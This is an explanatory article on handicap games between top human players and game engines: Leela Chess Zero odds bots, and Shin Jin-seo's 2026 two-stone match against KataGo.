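In the second game Naroditsky chose a passive opening that led to a nearly blocked position. Stockfish spent about 30 moves gradually preparing a pawn advance on the kingside, though its moves showed no obvious plan and Rybka rated the position as equal. Naroditsky grew tired, and on move 56 he lost the game by quickly playing a pawn move that Rybka briefly ranked first. He thought that waiting would probably have led to a draw.

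A human could still draw against Stockfish in a blocked position, but only by defending accurately for a very long time. Rybka was little help with this, and in the first game its poor evaluation of a locked queenside had hurt the player it was assisting.

Hikaru Nakamura played Stockfish 5 the following month. He could consult Rybka in two games, and in two others he played alone, with White and an extra pawn. Stockfish won each pair 1½–½. Rybka would have scored about the same without him, although two games are too few to rule out that he helped. An extra pawn had made for close matches with Rybka in 2008, but it was no longer enough for one of the world's best players.

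### How the Leela odds bots set problems

The best-known handicap engines of recent years are versions of Leela Chess Zero that play on the chess site Lichess. Each bot starts without a particular piece, such as a knight, a rook or the queen. According to the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the bots began with a suggestion from a member of the Leela team, who thought that a setting called contempt would make the engine play much better when behind in material.

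Leela's network normally estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss between equally strong players. When Leela is a knight down, nearly every move looks lost by that standard, so the search has little basis for choosing among them. AlphaGo had the same difficulty after it fell behind against Lee Sedol. A setting called contempt adjusts the estimates as if Leela were much stronger than its opponent. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives the knight-odds bot's contempt as 450 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of 93% from an equal position. Leela then favors complicated positions, where a stronger player has more chances to recover, over exchanges that simplify the game.

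The same settings make the bot choose its first few moves partly at random, which is Shannon's old remedy against memorised wins.

Even with contempt, the ordinary networks played worse as more of their pieces were missing, because they had learned from games that began with all the pieces on the board. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes particular trouble with missing bishops. The network seemed to evaluate the position as if the bishops were still there, and it neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence caused. An opponent did not have to steer the game towards this blind spot, because the handicap exposed it from the first move.

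Volunteers dealt with it by training networks for specific handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) explains that in the training games for knight odds, the version with contempt played against an engine that imitates strong human players, so the network could learn which positions such opponents tend to misplay. This resembles how the adversary that beat KataGo was trained, except that Leela learns to exploit people.

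The result can look like bad chess. Suppose Leela is a knight down and has two moves. One trades queens, after which a strong human wins 95% of the time. The other gives up a pawn, but the human must then find three difficult replies in a row or lose. If the human finds each reply 80% of the time, they find all three with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, so Leela wins about 49% of games. Minimax assumes the best replies and would choose the queen trade, because it leaves Leela less far behind.

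The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited but can't take advantage of someone who plays rock too often. To do that, the player has to choose paper more often, which an alert opponent could punish. This risk is acceptable for an odds bot because its usual opponents are human.

### Chess results from 2024 to 2026

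Nakamura played three of the bots at fast time limits:

| Nakamura's head start | Time limit | Nakamura's score | Rating lead implied for the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Bullet (under three minutes each) | Drawn match | 0 |
| Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 4½–9½ | About 130 points |
| Knight | Blitz | 2–14 | About 340 points |

Nakamura, described as the world number two in *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025), played the knight-odds match in spring 2025. He had planned only three games but kept playing in the hope of a second win, which he didn't get. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the extra rook to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose the rook-odds match too. The bot had better hardware by the rook match, so the two scores don't cleanly compare knight odds with rook odds.

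The fast time controls were also a large handicap for the human players. A player with three minutes can't check every trap, and these bots create as many as they can. At 20 minutes a game plus 5 seconds a move, an anonymous Israeli grandmaster had lost 4½–5½ at knight odds, according to the late-2024 thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. That was the best result anyone had achieved against the bot at any speed.

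People do win single games. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win in which the player used a 250-year-old gambit line to get a good position from the opening. A prepared opening comes closer to an exploit than trading pieces does, but one win doesn't show that it would work repeatedly, especially when the bot varies its early moves.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concluded that an extra rook no longer guarantees that a master will win a slow game. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players at a Jerusalem club played the bots, mostly at rook odds, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The players could win money for draws as well as wins, and the organisers supervised them to prevent cheating.

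In the first challenge of 2026, Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight ("queen for knight"), which put the human six points ahead by Shannon's values. The project offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2,500 who won a 30-game match. According to the thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, the player had to complete all 30 games within 16 hours, and Leela had White in every game. Also according to the thread, winning at these odds probably takes a grandmaster's strength at blitz, and players below FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster, generally can't win a blitz match even with a full queen's advantage.

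The challenge was over by March. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced a second challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight.

The humans who succeed mostly do so with a large enough head start and enough time to keep it. None of these results points to a blind spot people can use at will. The one clear blind spot, the missing bishops, arose because the engine had to play from an unfamiliar starting position, and the project could train the engine for that position.

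### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, receiving two handicap stones in each. The prize was 250 million won, including his playing fees, and a car. Most observers expected him to lose, and many thought one win would be a success, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

Two handicap stones put Black about a move and a half ahead, since having the first move in an ordinary game is worth half a move. White also received only half a point of komi. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the match, put the total advantage at 18 to 18.5 points. The newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), gave about 17. A reader's engine, quoted in a review of a course by Efimenko (2026), *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, gave 19.

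KataGo ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards available in 2020, and had at most 20 seconds for each move. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds of overtime. KataGo had to stop calculating while he thought.

| Game | Date | Length | Result for Shin | Points lost from an 18.5-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 moves | Resigned | At least 18.5 |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 moves | Won by 4.5 points | 14 |
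| 3 | 21 July | 221 moves | Won by 11.5 points | 7 |

**Game 1.** KataGo's second stone, on move 3, approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would play tricky moves aimed at him instead of the best moves. Morse says Shin responded too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it and started a fight in the centre. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that his estimated winning chances began at 99%, started to fall after move 70, and dropped below KataGo's by move 102. Such estimates are misleading in handicap games because they hold only if Black keeps playing as well as the engine.

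In game 2, Shin led KataGo into the flying dagger in the lower right corner. This opening had once been a blind spot for Go engines, but KataGo had trained on it. Shin played it to use up space and was not relying on a mistake. The sequence lasted until move 53 and covered nearly a quarter of the board, and his estimated winning chances were still 99% when it ended.

The flying dagger suited this purpose unusually well. Morse explains that in most corner openings, KataGo can stop halfway and play elsewhere, which often upsets a human's prepared sequence. The flying dagger is one of the few in which both players usually have to answer each other's moves. Shin had studied the correct replies with KataGo, so he could play the opening largely from memory.

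The rest of the game was much less controlled. On move 160 Shin cut off some of White's stones in the centre. His lead grew from 6 points to 8, but his estimated winning chances fell from 99% to 98% because the fight made the position less predictable. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate fell as low as 89%. Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was going to lose. He found the right sequence and won after about 4 hours and 50 minutes.

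In game 3, KataGo varied its opening and Shin answered solidly. He had said before the game that he would avoid fighting and take secure territory. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits this plan for the win. He attacked once, on move 80, but used the attack to build a large area from the top to the centre, which became territory. There was no major fight after that.

Morse thinks Shin gave up many of the 7 points on purpose, choosing slightly worse moves that left a simpler position. The loss averaged only 0.06 points per move over about 110 moves, and Morse found no move that he would call a mistake.

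### How far the time rules favoured Shin

In game 2, KataGo played about 145 moves in at most 48 minutes. That leaves at least four hours for Shin, or an average of 100 seconds per move, five times KataGo's limit. He could also spend most of that time on the few decisions that mattered, and keep thinking during KataGo's turns.

If KataGo had also been able to calculate during Shin's turns, it would have had up to six times as long, though it would have wasted some of that time on replies he didn't choose. Nobody has published an estimate of how many points the rest would be worth. Efimenko writes that the organisers chose the time advantage, together with the two stones, to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

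Other games suggest that time mattered a good deal. Fine Art wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who receive two stones, with one minute per move for each side. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game against KataGo, he would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. With a 20% chance per game, he would do so about 10% of the time. Shin is better than the average professional, and Fine Art is a different engine, so time is probably only part of the explanation.

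Lee Sedol had a similar experience after he retired. He told Korea JoongAng Daily, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, that he had lost to an engine with a two-stone handicap, and barely won a later game in which the engine had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time. But thinking time alone can't make up for a large difference in strength. Shin and three other top professionals had lost every even game to ELF OpenGo despite unlimited time.

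### A kept lead or a blind spot?

Shin's wins don't meet the test for an exploit. KataGo estimated that it was about 18 points behind at the start, and Morse says it was losing throughout game 2. In the cyclic attack, by contrast, KataGo rates itself as winning almost until it loses the ring. Morse says the cyclic attack played no part in Shin's wins. He thinks Shin could have tried it, but that it would have spoiled the match and that the most obvious versions no longer work.

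Shin did know his opponent very well. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* cites a 2022 Korean study in which his moves matched KataGo's first choice 37.5% of the time; the average for professionals was 28.5%. He had studied with KataGo for years, and anyone can download the engine and practise against it. Michael Adams had no such access to Hydra before their 2005 match.

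The article argues that the real gap between Shin and KataGo depends on his style, since he lost more than 18 points when he fought and only 7 when he avoided fighting. The pattern fits Shin's own account, but three games are too few to establish it. The final margin also measures skill imperfectly, because Shin was willing to give up points for safety.

Observers disagree about why avoiding fights helped. According to the article, the engine's faster calculation matters most in a fight. Morse thinks Shin read out sequences better than KataGo in all three games, but had difficulty judging which of several lines was best when all of them left him ahead. A settled board helps in either case because it leaves fewer sequences to calculate and fewer positions to judge.

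KataGo also made the games easier for Shin by playing few moves that were hard to answer. It has a handicap mode, trained on games in which one side could search more positions than the other. In this mode it plays more aggressively, on the assumption that a weaker opponent will miss some of the refutations. Morse at first thought the unusual move in game 1 meant that the mode was on, but he later understood that it was off, which made the move very surprising. He thinks KataGo might have won game 2 with the mode on.

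Shin told a Korean newspaper that the engine's weakness was being "too perfect", because it would not take unlikely gambles when it was behind. Avoiding such gambles is sensible against an equal, but it helps a human who is protecting a lead. The Leela odds bots do take them, which is a large part of why an extra knight or even a rook often isn't enough to beat them. Shin also said nobody can now beat AI on even terms.

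The sponsors plan another match in 2027. Morse expects they may keep the two stones but turn on handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during the human's turns. If Shin plays again under those rules, the result should help show how much of his success depended on the settings.
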